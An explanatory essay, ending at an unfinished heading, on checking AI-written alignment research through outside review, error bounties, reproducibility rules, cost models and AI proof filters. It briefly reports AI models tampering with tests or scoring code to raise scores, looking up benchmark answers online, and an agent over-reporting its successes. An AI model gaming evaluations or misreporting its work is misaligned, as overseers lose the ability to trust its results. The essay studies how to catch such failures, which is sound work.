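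Companies can also give access to selected researchers outside government. NIST, the US standards agency, describes two findings by outside evaluators. The research organisation METR saw models tamper with the tests or scoring code to raise their scores. The company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

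Selected reviewers can have much better access than the public, including to internals and training data, which only the successful teams had in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. For research on an unreleased model, five people with that access might be more useful than thousands who can read only the paper.

But somebody has to choose the five, which gives up the main benefit of open publication. If the company chooses them, it can avoid its harshest critics, and reviewers who hope to be invited back may soften their conclusions. A confidentiality agreement could also stop them from warning anyone. An independent body could choose the reviewers instead, and the agreement could guarantee their right to publish a verdict without the secret details. Companies might then share less, because they would have less control over what was published.

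Another option is to repeat the experiment on a publicly downloadable model and publish that version in full. Outsiders could then check the code and reasoning, and might catch a mistake like the shortened stories. They still wouldn't know whether the result held for the secret model, and Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that it might not.

If publishing a finding could enable misuse, a company can delay publication. It could share a new jailbreak privately with other developers, give them time to fix their models, and then release the full paper. Delay suits problems that developers can fix within weeks or months. It does little for a safety assessment if the company deploys the model before anyone outside the company can read the evidence.

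### What openness changes in the break-even model

Outside readers lower the false acceptance rate, f, only when they catch errors before anyone acts on them. Suppose a company's own reviewers wrongly accept 20% of unsound outputs, and the company publishes everything they accept. If 7.3% of those outputs get one close outside reader, who has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw, f falls from 20% to 19.6%. For high-stakes work, this saves about 0.03 steps of capability.

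If every accepted output had three such readers, f would fall to about 7%. The break-even point would drop from 35% to 18%, a saving of 1.3 steps. These readers would cost the company nothing, but their time has other uses. If we count it at 5 units per reading, the same as the company's own reviews, the saving falls to 0.8 steps. For low-stakes work, the break-even point would then rise from 7.6% to 11%, so the readers' time would be better spent elsewhere.

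The 30% is probably optimistic, because errors that one review has missed tend to be harder to spot. Openness can also lower s, the share of sound outputs that people accept, if mistaken public criticism leads them to ignore good work.

Publication also changes how many people use a result. If twice as many companies adopt it, the value of a sound result (V) and the harm from an unsound one (L) both double. This lowers the break-even point for high-stakes work only slightly, from 35% to 33%.

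Most of the possible gain therefore comes from having outsiders closely read the few results that matter most. A company could publish the studies that a deployment decision depends on, say which conclusions it is relying on, and give outsiders enough time to check them before it deploys.

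## Do payments for finding errors work?

A company that wants outsiders to read its most important results closely could offer an error bounty. The computer scientist Donald Knuth set an early example by sending cheques to readers who found errors in his books. CSWR's *A Bug Bounty* applies the idea to a course website, where students can report anything from typos to flawed logic. Google and Microsoft run much larger schemes that pay people who find security flaws in their software.

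### When is a search worth the effort?

A bounty pays for errors, whether they took a minute or a month to find, so it draws people to papers that they expect to be wrong. For someone who only wants the money, searching is worthwhile if

chance of finding an error × reward > cost of searching

An expert's chance of finding a serious flaw in a paper is the chance that the paper contains one multiplied by the chance that the expert would notice it. Suppose a day's search costs $1,200 of the expert's time, and the expert has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw if there is one. With a $12,000 reward, the expected payment covers that cost only if the paper has at least a one-in-three chance of being flawed. If the chance is only 5%, the reward must be at least $80,000. Experts therefore spend little time searching papers that look sound, even if a company is about to rely on them.

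Each failed search also makes the next one less attractive. If a paper starts out 50% likely to be unsound, the first searcher can expect to earn $1,800. After that search fails, the chance of a flaw drops to 41%, and the second searcher can expect about $1,480. After another failure the chance is 33%, and a third searcher would expect slightly less than the $1,200 it costs to look. People who knew about the earlier searches would stop there, even though the paper still had a one-in-three chance of being unsound.

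An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a paper is sound unless the sponsor knows how many people looked for errors and how hard. If nobody looked, the paper is still 50% likely to be unsound. Five independent, unsuccessful searches would have lowered that to 14%, and ten to 3%.

### A bounty for psychology papers

The University of Bern's ERROR programme (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) avoids some of this uncertainty by paying people for checking a paper as well as for finding errors in it. According to the university's *ERROR* page, the team chooses psychology papers for their importance or the value of replicating them, finds someone suitable to check each one, and decides how serious any errors are. The programme has 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) to spend between February 2024 and January 2028.

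Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers earn up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. Authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports that even a reviewer who finds nothing gets at least $285.

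ERROR asks authors for permission, partly because it needs their data and code. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers and received permission for only 17. Many authors never replied, and some had lost the data or could not legally share it. Authors who agree may be more careful than average, in which case ERROR will underestimate how common errors are.

The ERROR programme planned to review 100 papers in four years. At a steady pace, it would have finished about 35 by July 2025. By then it had published four full reviews, one of which found a major error affecting a core conclusion (Elson 2025, *The ERROR project*). According to a news report in Science (2026), cash had not been enough to get scientists to spot errors, so ERROR was now promising them a publication too.

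Money may still help more than simply asking. Ruben Arslan, one of ERROR's leaders, put an anonymous form online for people to report errors in his work. He writes in *Bug Bounty Program* that it received only one submission, so he began offering rewards.

Four reviews are too few to show whether the scheme is worth its cost, and *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still lists estimating this as a goal. Paid reviews can also miss errors. ERROR's first reviewer found only minor errors in a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, but Wessel then ran a simulation that estimated a 96% chance that the dataset still contained at least one error.

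Consent should be less of a problem for AI-generated alignment research. An automated researcher has no career to protect, and the company running it already has the data and code. Finding reviewers could be just as hard, though. ERROR's reviewers are often PhD students or recent graduates, for whom criticising an established researcher is risky. Junior alignment researchers might see a similar risk in embarrassing an AI company they hope to work for.

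### How curl's bounty ended

Software bounties have a much longer record. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. Over nearly seven years it paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, which is very good value for software used so widely.

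For most of that time, more than 15% of the reports were correct. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, as people sent in long, confident reports written by AI. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) analyzes one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the reported crash never happened.

The payments were large enough to make such reports worth sending. Someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $1,150 profits on average from any report that costs less than $11.50 to produce, and AI can write one for much less. The people who receive the report then have to spend time checking it. curl had seven people to check reports, and assessing one took them anywhere from hours to several days, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

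curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. By April the fake reports were no longer a problem and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos*. This doesn't prove that the money had caused the trouble. Ruby, Node and Rails also had paid bounties and saw no similar surge in reports, and AI models were improving during the same months.

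Ending the bounty didn't reduce the workload either. Reports soon arrived at twice the 2025 rate, and they took longer to assess because they were better. In July, curl refused all vulnerability reports to give its team a rest, according to the Russian site Linux.org.ru (2026). It received about ten reports a day for several days in October, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that the team can't ignore the reports because they are typically accurate and some describe real vulnerabilities.

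So a bounty may be unnecessary where AI has made searching very easy, since people will do it just for the credit. The new reports also show that a bounty can miss many vulnerabilities. Before the middle of 2026, Stenberg expected curl to publish at least 60 that year, while the bounty had turned up 87 in nearly seven years. Some of the new ones may be in recent code, but many were probably already there while the bounty was running.

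Other schemes have had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for OpenAI and other companies, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were wrong or of poor quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and its organisers thought that balance had to change, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. GitHub is keeping its bounty and says in *Raising the bar* that working with outside researchers is one of the most effective ways to improve security.

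Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

### Keeping out bad claims

curl first tried asking reporters whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it, the Linux news site LWN reports. Bans didn't work well because people could open a new account the next day.

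Some programmes charge a deposit. Cantina's *Deposits for bounty submissions* gives the example of a $100 deposit, which finders get back if their claim is right or an honest mistake. They lose it if they send spam or exaggerate how serious the problem is. With that deposit, someone sending spam reports that each had a 1% chance of winning $1,150 would lose an average of nearly $90 per report.

But an expert still has to read the claim to tell spam from an honest mistake, and an hour of their time at $150 costs more than the deposit. Stenberg decided against charging curl's reporters because international payments and refund disputes would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings. Dishonest sponsors could also run a bounty just to keep the deposits. A commenter on Bram Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* suggested giving forfeited deposits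 to charity.

A programme can instead accept claims only from people with a good record. Node.js now has a requirement based on "Signal", a reputation score from HackerOne, which many projects use to receive reports. The same reader says that another platform, Sherlock, requires at least two valid findings and a success rate above 20%. curl's reporters as a group would have fallen short of that rate even in the good years. Such rules save time but shut out newcomers, including someone who finds a serious flaw while trying to build on a paper.

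Programmes can also require a working demonstration of the flaw, which would have immediately exposed the nonexistent crash reported to curl. This requirement makes more work for honest finders, and careless ones may send AI-written demonstrations that are also hard to check. In alignment research, a demonstration can take a lot of computing, as it did when Chandna and colleagues challenged the RLHF study, and there may be nothing to run if the flaw is in a conceptual argument.

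Since 26 October 2026, curl has assessed all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public so that more people can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) expects this to spread the work but not to reduce the work per report. An alignment bounty could also assess error reports in public for any research that is safe to publish.

### What would an alignment bounty need?

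The sponsor would have to define an error before anyone started looking. This is difficult even for software. In November 2026, curl received a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic service that scans open-source code. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no security risk, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the vulnerability it described.

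Anthropic correctly identified a problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but only five met curl's definition of a vulnerability, which curl had recently made stricter. If each finding had earned $1,150, the choice of definition would have changed the total payment by about $41,000.

In alignment research, the easiest errors to define are those that anyone can check against the files, such as a reported score that the code does not produce or a step that the paper leaves out. The RLHF study, for example, does not mention that its program shortened the stories. A bounty could pay a modest sum for showing that the program cut them, and more for showing that the main result disappears without the cut. The first claim would be quick to settle, but Wen and colleagues would probably contest the second, since they defend the design as realistic.

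Flawed interpretation is a harder case, though ERROR does count it, along with coding mistakes, mismatches between code and paper, and inaccurate citations. One possible rule for alignment research is that the finder must give another explanation that fits all the reported results and would make the paper's conclusion false. This rule would cover the AI-written paper that concluded from a few failures that no internal signal would work, because the finder would only need to point out that an untested signal might work.

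A determined finder can think of alternative explanations for almost any experimental result, so the judge would have to decide which are plausible. The sponsor could pay a little for a plausible alternative and the rest if a new experiment supports it. That won't work when no safe experiment can settle the question. The sponsor would then be paying finders to persuade the judge, and they would look for the errors that judges most readily recognise.

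The judge must also be independent. A company deciding claims against its own safety research would save money and embarrassment by rejecting them, while finders have an incentive to exaggerate. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem. ERROR arbitrates between authors and reviewers, and an outside body could do the same for alignment research, with the company handing over the prize money in advance. But its judges would need the same expertise as the reviewers, who are already in short supply.

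One reader of Elson's letter worried that an author could plant a mistake and split the reward with a friend. Arslan replied that ERROR does not let authors nominate their own papers or choose reviewers. Elson added that a paper must already be influential to qualify, which makes planting a mistake for a few thousand francs unlikely to be worthwhile. The scheme would be much more attractive if AI could write a flawed paper for a few dollars and the bounty covered any paper. An alignment sponsor should therefore choose which results to cover, starting with those that a deployment decision depends on.

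The sponsor could also plant errors and pay people for finding them. If it announced that a quarter of the papers contained a planted flaw, more people would think it worth looking, and the share of planted flaws they caught would show how thorough the search had been. If they caught only three out of 20, an unclaimed bounty on another paper would be weak evidence that the paper was sound. But the planted flaws might be easier to spot than the real ones.

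ERROR may provide an early test of these payments in AI research. By August 2024, its team had applied to the Swiss National Science Foundation for money to expand into that field. The Alignment Journal welcomes refutations of published results, so it could give people who find errors a place to publish them, which ERROR's reviewers seem to want.

### The cost of judging claims

In the break-even model, a bounty lowers f if finders catch errors in time. It raises C, because the company has to pay the rewards and someone has to judge the claims. It can also lower s if judges uphold mistaken claims against sound research.

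Suppose a company offers a bounty of 50 units for finding a flaw in any high-stakes output that passes review. That is ten times the cost of a search, as in the $12,000 example. One outsider searches each output and has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, so f falls from 20% to 14%. Judging a claim costs 5 units, as much as a review. If every claim is right, the break-even point falls from 35% to 30%, a saving of 0.31 steps of capability.

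False claims quickly reduce this saving. It is about 0.24 steps if 15% of claims are right, as in curl's better years, and about 0.1 if 5% are right. If fewer than about one claim in 30 is right, the company would be better off with no bounty. For low-stakes work, the bounty raises the break-even point from 7.6% to 10% even if every claim is right, because the reward is five times the harm it prevents.

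Paying an expert a flat 5 units to read each accepted output would save about as much as the bounty does when nobody files false claims. The company would also know that somebody had read each one. A bounty does better when people have a reason to suspect a particular result, since they can find the error for much less than a full search costs.

Bounties become less useful as AI becomes more reliable. If 80% of outputs are sound, only about 5% of those that pass review are unsound. The reward would then have to exceed 300 units to make a search worthwhile, which is more than the 200 units of harm an error would do. A company could instead pay experts to read the few results it relies on most and keep a smaller bounty open for anyone who happens to notice a mistake.

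## What do reproducibility requirements catch?

Searching for errors takes less work when the researchers have to hand over what a checker needs. Journals, conferences and companies can impose four rules of this kind, and each reveals different errors.

**Releasing code and data** lets readers compare a paper's description with what its authors did. The RLHF study had shortened its stories, which Chandna and colleagues were able to discover only because its code was public.

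**Reproduction** means rerunning a study with its own data and code to check whether they produce the reported results. It can expose a typing mistake in a table, a missing file or an invented score. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) reports that in social science, failed reproductions are more common than fabricated data, and that they come from missing details and fragile code rather than deceit. But rerunning can't expose a bug in the analysis, because the same bug will produce the same number again.

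**Replication** means testing a claim again with new data, new models or newly written code. It can show that a result depended on a quirk of one dataset, as when Anthropic's agents found a training method that worked on maths but made the model worse at code. Replication takes more work than reproduction, and a failed replication is harder to interpret because the new study may have its own flaws.

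Preregistration, or fixing the plan before seeing the results, exposes selective reporting. Suppose a useless training method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. An agent that tries it 20 times and reports only the best attempt has a 64% chance of reporting a pass. Rerunning that attempt with the same random settings would give the same score, so it wouldn't reveal the selection. If the agent had to register every attempt in advance, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with their frozen papers, a reviewer could see the other 19.

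### What happened when NeurIPS asked for code

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes the reproducibility programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The conference expected code releases for accepted papers with new algorithms, but did not require them. Authors also had to fill in a checklist about their methods, and volunteers could sign up to reproduce accepted papers.

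The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, because releasing code was becoming more common across the field.

Many reviewers ignored the code that authors supplied. In a survey after the reviews, reviewers reported 5,298 cases with code. They had looked at it in 2,255 of them and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the cases with code. But in 3,881 cases without code, reviewers wished they had it.

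The checklist was of limited help, partly because authors assessed their own papers. About 40% said they had supplied code with their initial submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. A third of reviewers found the checklist useful. The volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted.

Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. It got more authors to release their code, but whether they also made fewer mistakes is unknown.

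Release rates seem to have changed little since. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to check what materials accompanied 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers. A third came with all the code, data and trained models needed to rerun the main result. Another 44% had code but no trained model, and 13% had no code. About 77% therefore had code, though this count and the earlier one used different methods. The conference evidently still accepts experimental papers without code. In 2026 NeurIPS also invited papers that reproduce or replicate published claims, including papers that use AI to do so.

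### Finding errors in results that reproduce

An experiment by the Institute for Replication, which checks social science research, shows how much rerunning can miss. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report it in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published paper, its data and its code. The teams had to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors, and suggest two further checks on the findings.

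Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. The "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

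The organisers chose papers they knew contained coding errors, and had already reproduced the selected results themselves. So nearly every human-only team was able to reproduce the published numbers, but those teams still found an average of 1.7 major errors. A major error was one that could in theory affect the paper's claim, such as merging two datasets incorrectly. These papers would have passed a rule that only required the numbers to match.

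In one experiment, people with ChatGPT reproduced about as many results as people without it but found fewer than half as many major errors. The experiment doesn't establish why, but people who run the code themselves may also read it and notice mistakes as they go. If so, a company that hands reproduction over to AI could miss some of the errors that people used to find.

The figures for AI are badly out of date. The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and the AI-led teams often had to move files and code back and forth by hand. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound. By June 2026, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues had published *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*.

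### How cheap has rerunning become?

Reproducing research takes people a lot of time. One effort needed 347 researchers to cover 110 social science papers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026). AI agents can now do much of this work if the authors have released files that run.

CORE-Bench gives an agent a paper's code, its data and a short instruction file, then tests whether the agent can get the code running and answer a question about the output. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version and several others solved 97.4%. These tasks came from papers whose code was already known to work.

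Nadgir and colleagues also timed five people reproducing results from 20 other papers, with and without an agent. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything after the initial set-up without help. All five people co-wrote the study and chose papers that needed little computing, so the time saved may differ for other people and papers.

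Salunkhe and colleagues set a harder test. They gave agents 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, along with any released materials, and asked them to recover one central result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and a trained model. The best success rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed success.

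The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and stronger models would probably do better. The agents also gave up early, using an average of only 29% of the available computing time in failed attempts. But agents also struggled on the physics papers in *PRBench* (2026), where the best agent scored 34% and none fully reproduced a paper.

The agents' reports need to be checked. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but an AI auditor that examined the logs confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, listing 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

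Failures are also hard to interpret. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number too far from the published one. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with, so they can't tell whether the agent made a mistake, the result varies by chance, or the paper is wrong.

A much larger reproduction effort ran into the same difficulty. In summer 2026, the AI company Hugging Face invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, with an automated judge checking their records. In 19 days, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim, 266 were reproduced in full, and 23% had at least one claim that someone had falsified or disputed. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results, and an expert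 would have to work out who was right.

Some entries hardly tested the paper they were meant to reproduce. JIghomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* concerns an alignment paper about deception probes, which try to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity. The experiment measured a Claude model's accuracy on five maths problems (40%), which has almost no bearing on whether the probes work. The entry did label its findings "toy-scale" and claimed no verified results. A company that required only "a reproduction attempt" could receive many like it.

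### A result that reproduces and is still wrong

In a hypothetical study of sycophancy, researchers write 500 questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, and count how often a model corrects the user. The model does so 60% of the time before training and 95% of the time after. The researchers conclude that their training method makes the model give its honest view whatever the user thinks.

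The researchers release everything, and an independent team reruns the test and gets exactly 95%. The researchers had registered their plan, so they didn't pick a convenient test afterwards. Another team writes 500 new questions using the same method, trains a different model, and sees a similar improvement.

But the user is wrong in every question, so a model that always contradicted the user would score 100%. Suppose someone adds 500 questions in which the user is right. The original model agrees with the user on 90% of them and the trained model on only 30%. Across all 1,000 questions, accuracy has fallen from 75% to 62.5% because the method has taught the model to disagree. A standard test of general knowledge might not reveal this either, because its questions don't include a user's opinion.

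Releasing the questions lets readers notice the problem, and preregistration lets reviewers notice it before anyone pays for the training. Rerunning the test cannot reveal it, and replication does so only if the new team measures the claim differently, for instance by asking each question with and without the user's opinion.

In the original version of CORE-Bench, agents could answer 20 of the 45 tasks without reproducing anything. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a graph, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's usual order of colours. Rerunning the benchmark would have produced the same high scores. Once agents were good enough to use these shortcuts, Nadgir and colleagues found them by examining records of what the agents had done.

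### Should hostile replication be the default?

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment needs stricter rules than the rest of AI research. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something and care about its average performance, whereas alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when provoked. One rare failure could matter more than thousands of successes, and a model may behave well only because it is being tested. Navaie concludes that people should treat a safety claim as false until it has survived a serious attempt to disprove it.

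The proposed code has eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses and release their code, data and models before publication, with exceptions for dangerous information. For any major safety claim, they would also commission at least one independent replication by a team that tries to prove the claim wrong.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. Searching later papers would be a better test. Navaie also judged only ten papers, and did so alone, whereas the registered plan calls for at least 30 papers and a second judge. Readers can see this shortfall because the plan is public, which is a small point in favour of preregistration.

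The bigger problem is cost. If a hostile replication takes an expert two weeks, or 80 hours at $150 an hour, the labor costs $12,000. One training run like those in the dispute over the RLHF study, three days on eight processors, would add about $1,150 at the $2 per processor-hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume, for a total of around $13,000.

Doing this for all 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed would take about 128,000 hours, more than the 108,000 hours of reviewing that the field might supply in a year. Doing it for only the 20 results that matter most to a deployment decision would take 1,600 hours and cost about $260,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

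If half of an AI's outputs are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, about 18% of accepted outputs are unsound. A replication that catches four in five of those has about a 15% chance of catching an error, so it is worth $13,000 if an error would cost more than about $90,000. An unsafe deployment could easily cost more than that, but a flawed idea for a training method usually won't.

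Navaie's argument is therefore convincing for major safety claims, which are the claims the principle names. Elsewhere, Navaie asks for adversarial replication by several teams before anyone accepts "any safety claim". That would leave most claims waiting, because AI agents now produce research faster than people have time to replicate it.

### Closed, retired and expensive models

The studies in these benchmarks are easier to check than much of alignment research. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that needed a paid or closed model, which ruled out 15 papers in the pool they audited. Nadgir and colleagues' timed experiment also left out models that a company runs on its own servers. But many alignment studies are about such models, and companies keep some of these models entirely internal.

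A company may withdraw even a model that anyone can pay to use, and then nobody outside the company can rerun a study of its behaviour. Repeating the study on the next version is a replication, and if the result differs, the original researchers can reasonably answer that the model has changed.

The software around a model also affects its results. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher on CORE-Bench with one version of Codex CLI, the program through which it ran commands, than with a later version, where it wrote only a quarter as much text. A paper that named the model but not the Codex CLI version would omit a detail that greatly affected the result.

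Companies could keep retired models available to outside checkers, and researchers could record every software version they used. Researchers can also publish the full transcripts, as Salunkhe and colleagues did. Another team can't make an AI agent repeat itself word for word, but it can grade the same transcripts again and compare the verdicts. Regrading would catch a careless or biased grader, but it would not show whether the model usually behaves as it did in those transcripts.

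Large training runs are harder to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues limited their benchmark to results that needed at most 96 hours on an H100 (a common AI processor), or about $190 of computing. Even so, agents succeeded in only one of 48 attempts in the most expensive group. They used just 6.2% of their available time, so the attempts probably failed because these experiments were more complicated.

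Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a leading model, however skilled they are. The company that trained it can release the model or give checkers access to it, so they can at least rerun the tests.

### Effects on the break-even point

Releasing code and registering plans mostly lower C, the cost of a review, because the reviewer no longer has to guess what the researchers did. If this saves a fifth of the reviewer's time, the break-even point for low-stakes work falls from 7.6% to 6.5%. That is a saving of 0.24 steps of capability, compared with only 0.05 steps for high-stakes work.

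Preregistration can also raise p, the share of outputs that are sound. If agents submit a quarter fewer unsound results because cherry-picking lucky ones would be obvious, the odds of soundness rise by a third. An AI could then be about 0.4 steps weaker and still reach any given break-even point.

Reproduction lowers f, the share of unsound outputs that reviewers accept. The earlier calculations valued a week of an expert's time at 100 units, so a $12 attempt by an agent adds 0.2 units to C. If the attempt exposes a fifth of the errors that reviewers would have missed, and every sound result reproduces, the break-even point for high-stakes work falls from 35% to 30%, saving 0.27 steps. Reproduction doesn't catch errors like the one in the sycophancy study, because results with such errors reproduce perfectly.

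An unreliable agent can cancel the gain by lowering s, the share of sound outputs that people accept. If the agent could reproduce only 41% of the results that should reproduce, and the company rejected all the others, s would fall from 90% to 37%. The break-even point would rise to 37% for high-stakes work and 16% for low-stakes work, even though fewer errors would get through. A company using such an agent should have a person investigate each failed reproduction before rejecting the research.

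## How far can AI tools extend a human reviewer?

Reviewers spend much of their time on research that turns out to be wrong. If only 5% of an AI's outputs are sound, a reviewer has to read 20 of them, on average, to find one sound result. An AI tool could filter the outputs before the reviewer starts, or point out likely errors as the reviewer reads. For some mathematics, a program can check the whole argument.

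### Filtering before anyone reads

A filter discards unsound outputs, but it will also discard some sound ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measure the trade-off by the number of outputs a person has to review for each sound result that gets through:

reviews per sound result = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − R))

As before, p is the share of outputs that are sound. T is the share of unsound outputs that the filter removes, and R is its false rejection rate, the share of sound outputs it removes.

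Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are sound, and the filter rejects 60% of the unsound outputs (T) and 5% of the sound ones (R). On average it keeps 47.5 sound outputs and 380 unsound ones, so the reviewer reads nine outputs per sound result instead of 20. If T were 90%, the reviewer would read three. The saving shrinks as the AI improves. When half the outputs are sound, the first filter only reduces the number of reviews per sound result from 2 to 1.4.

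Accuracy is a poor goal for a filter, because one that rejected all 1,000 outputs would be 95% accurate. Nie and colleagues instead cap R, to protect the few sound results, and then maximize T.

### How OSVerify works

At Stanford University, Nie and colleagues built OSVerify, a filter for mathematical proofs. It relies on the idea that checking a specific claimed error is easier than searching a long proof for anything wrong. A proposer therefore looks for possible errors, and a validator checks whether each one is real.

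A language model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each of those in two unless it is too small to divide. Counting the whole proof, this gives up to seven pieces. For each piece, the proposer reads the problem and the full proof but focuses on that piece. It lists anything that might invalidate the proof, so many of its objections are trivial or mistaken.

The validator then receives one alleged error at a time, again with the problem and the full proof, and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify repeats this 16 times and records the share of "substantial" answers. The proof's score is the highest share among its alleged errors, since one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold, which users choose to keep R below their limit.

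One proof in Nie and colleagues' tests, about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, assumes that every cut runs all the way across the big rectangle. A reader following the whole argument could easily accept that assumption. Someone who had to check only that assumption might quickly think of a counterexample, such as one wide rectangle on top of two squares, where the cut between the squares stops halfway up.

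Experts had originally labelled that proof valid. Nie and colleagues rechecked the 42 proofs in this dataset that the experts had approved and found that five (12%) were invalid. The proofs were solutions to competition problems with known answers, and the experts had graded them step by step.

### How much reading it saves

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with simple voting, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times and the filter rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. They also trained a version of the validator on examples of substantial and insubstantial errors. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method removed while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

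| Source of the proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam, a university competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify, recent competition problems | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof, research problems | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Based on the research-level figures, if 5% of an AI's proofs were sound, a reviewer would do about 14 reviews per sound result with voting, 9.4 with OSVerify, and 8.5 with the trained validator.

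These results come from gpt-oss-120b. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model to imitate a future in which the problems are too hard for the checker to solve. A stronger model would probably do better on the same proofs.

The figures are also optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same proofs they tested. The research-level set contained only 35 valid proofs, so a 5% limit allowed only one of them to be rejected. In a stricter test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting with the same target rejected no proofs.

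An alignment company would need at least 45 outputs that it knew were sound to be 90% confident that R is below 5%, and more if the filter rejected any of them. For arguments about what a safety test shows, experts might not agree on 45 that are sound.

### Mistakes in papers that were right

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, using stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11. Human experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. In another paper, on a number theory conjecture that had been open for more than 50 years, OSVerify found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

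The main conclusions of all 11 preprints still held after the mistakes were corrected. A company that discarded every paper with a confirmed mistake would have lost 11 important results. For work this valuable, the list of errors is more useful than the verdict, because a person can check each error and ask the author to fix it.

It's hard to say how much expert time this saved, because the account of the 11 preprints doesn't give the number of false alarms or how long the experts took to confirm the real mistakes. If an expert needs an hour to dismiss each false alarm, a tool that raises ten per paper will take up ten hours of the expert's time on each one.

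OSVerify has so far been a tool for mathematics, where an error either breaks a proof or doesn't. The validator would be harder to apply to the AI-written paper that tested a few internal signals and concluded that none would work. It would have to assess whether a handful of failures is enough evidence for such a broad claim, and reviewers disagree on judgements of that kind.

### A review for every paper

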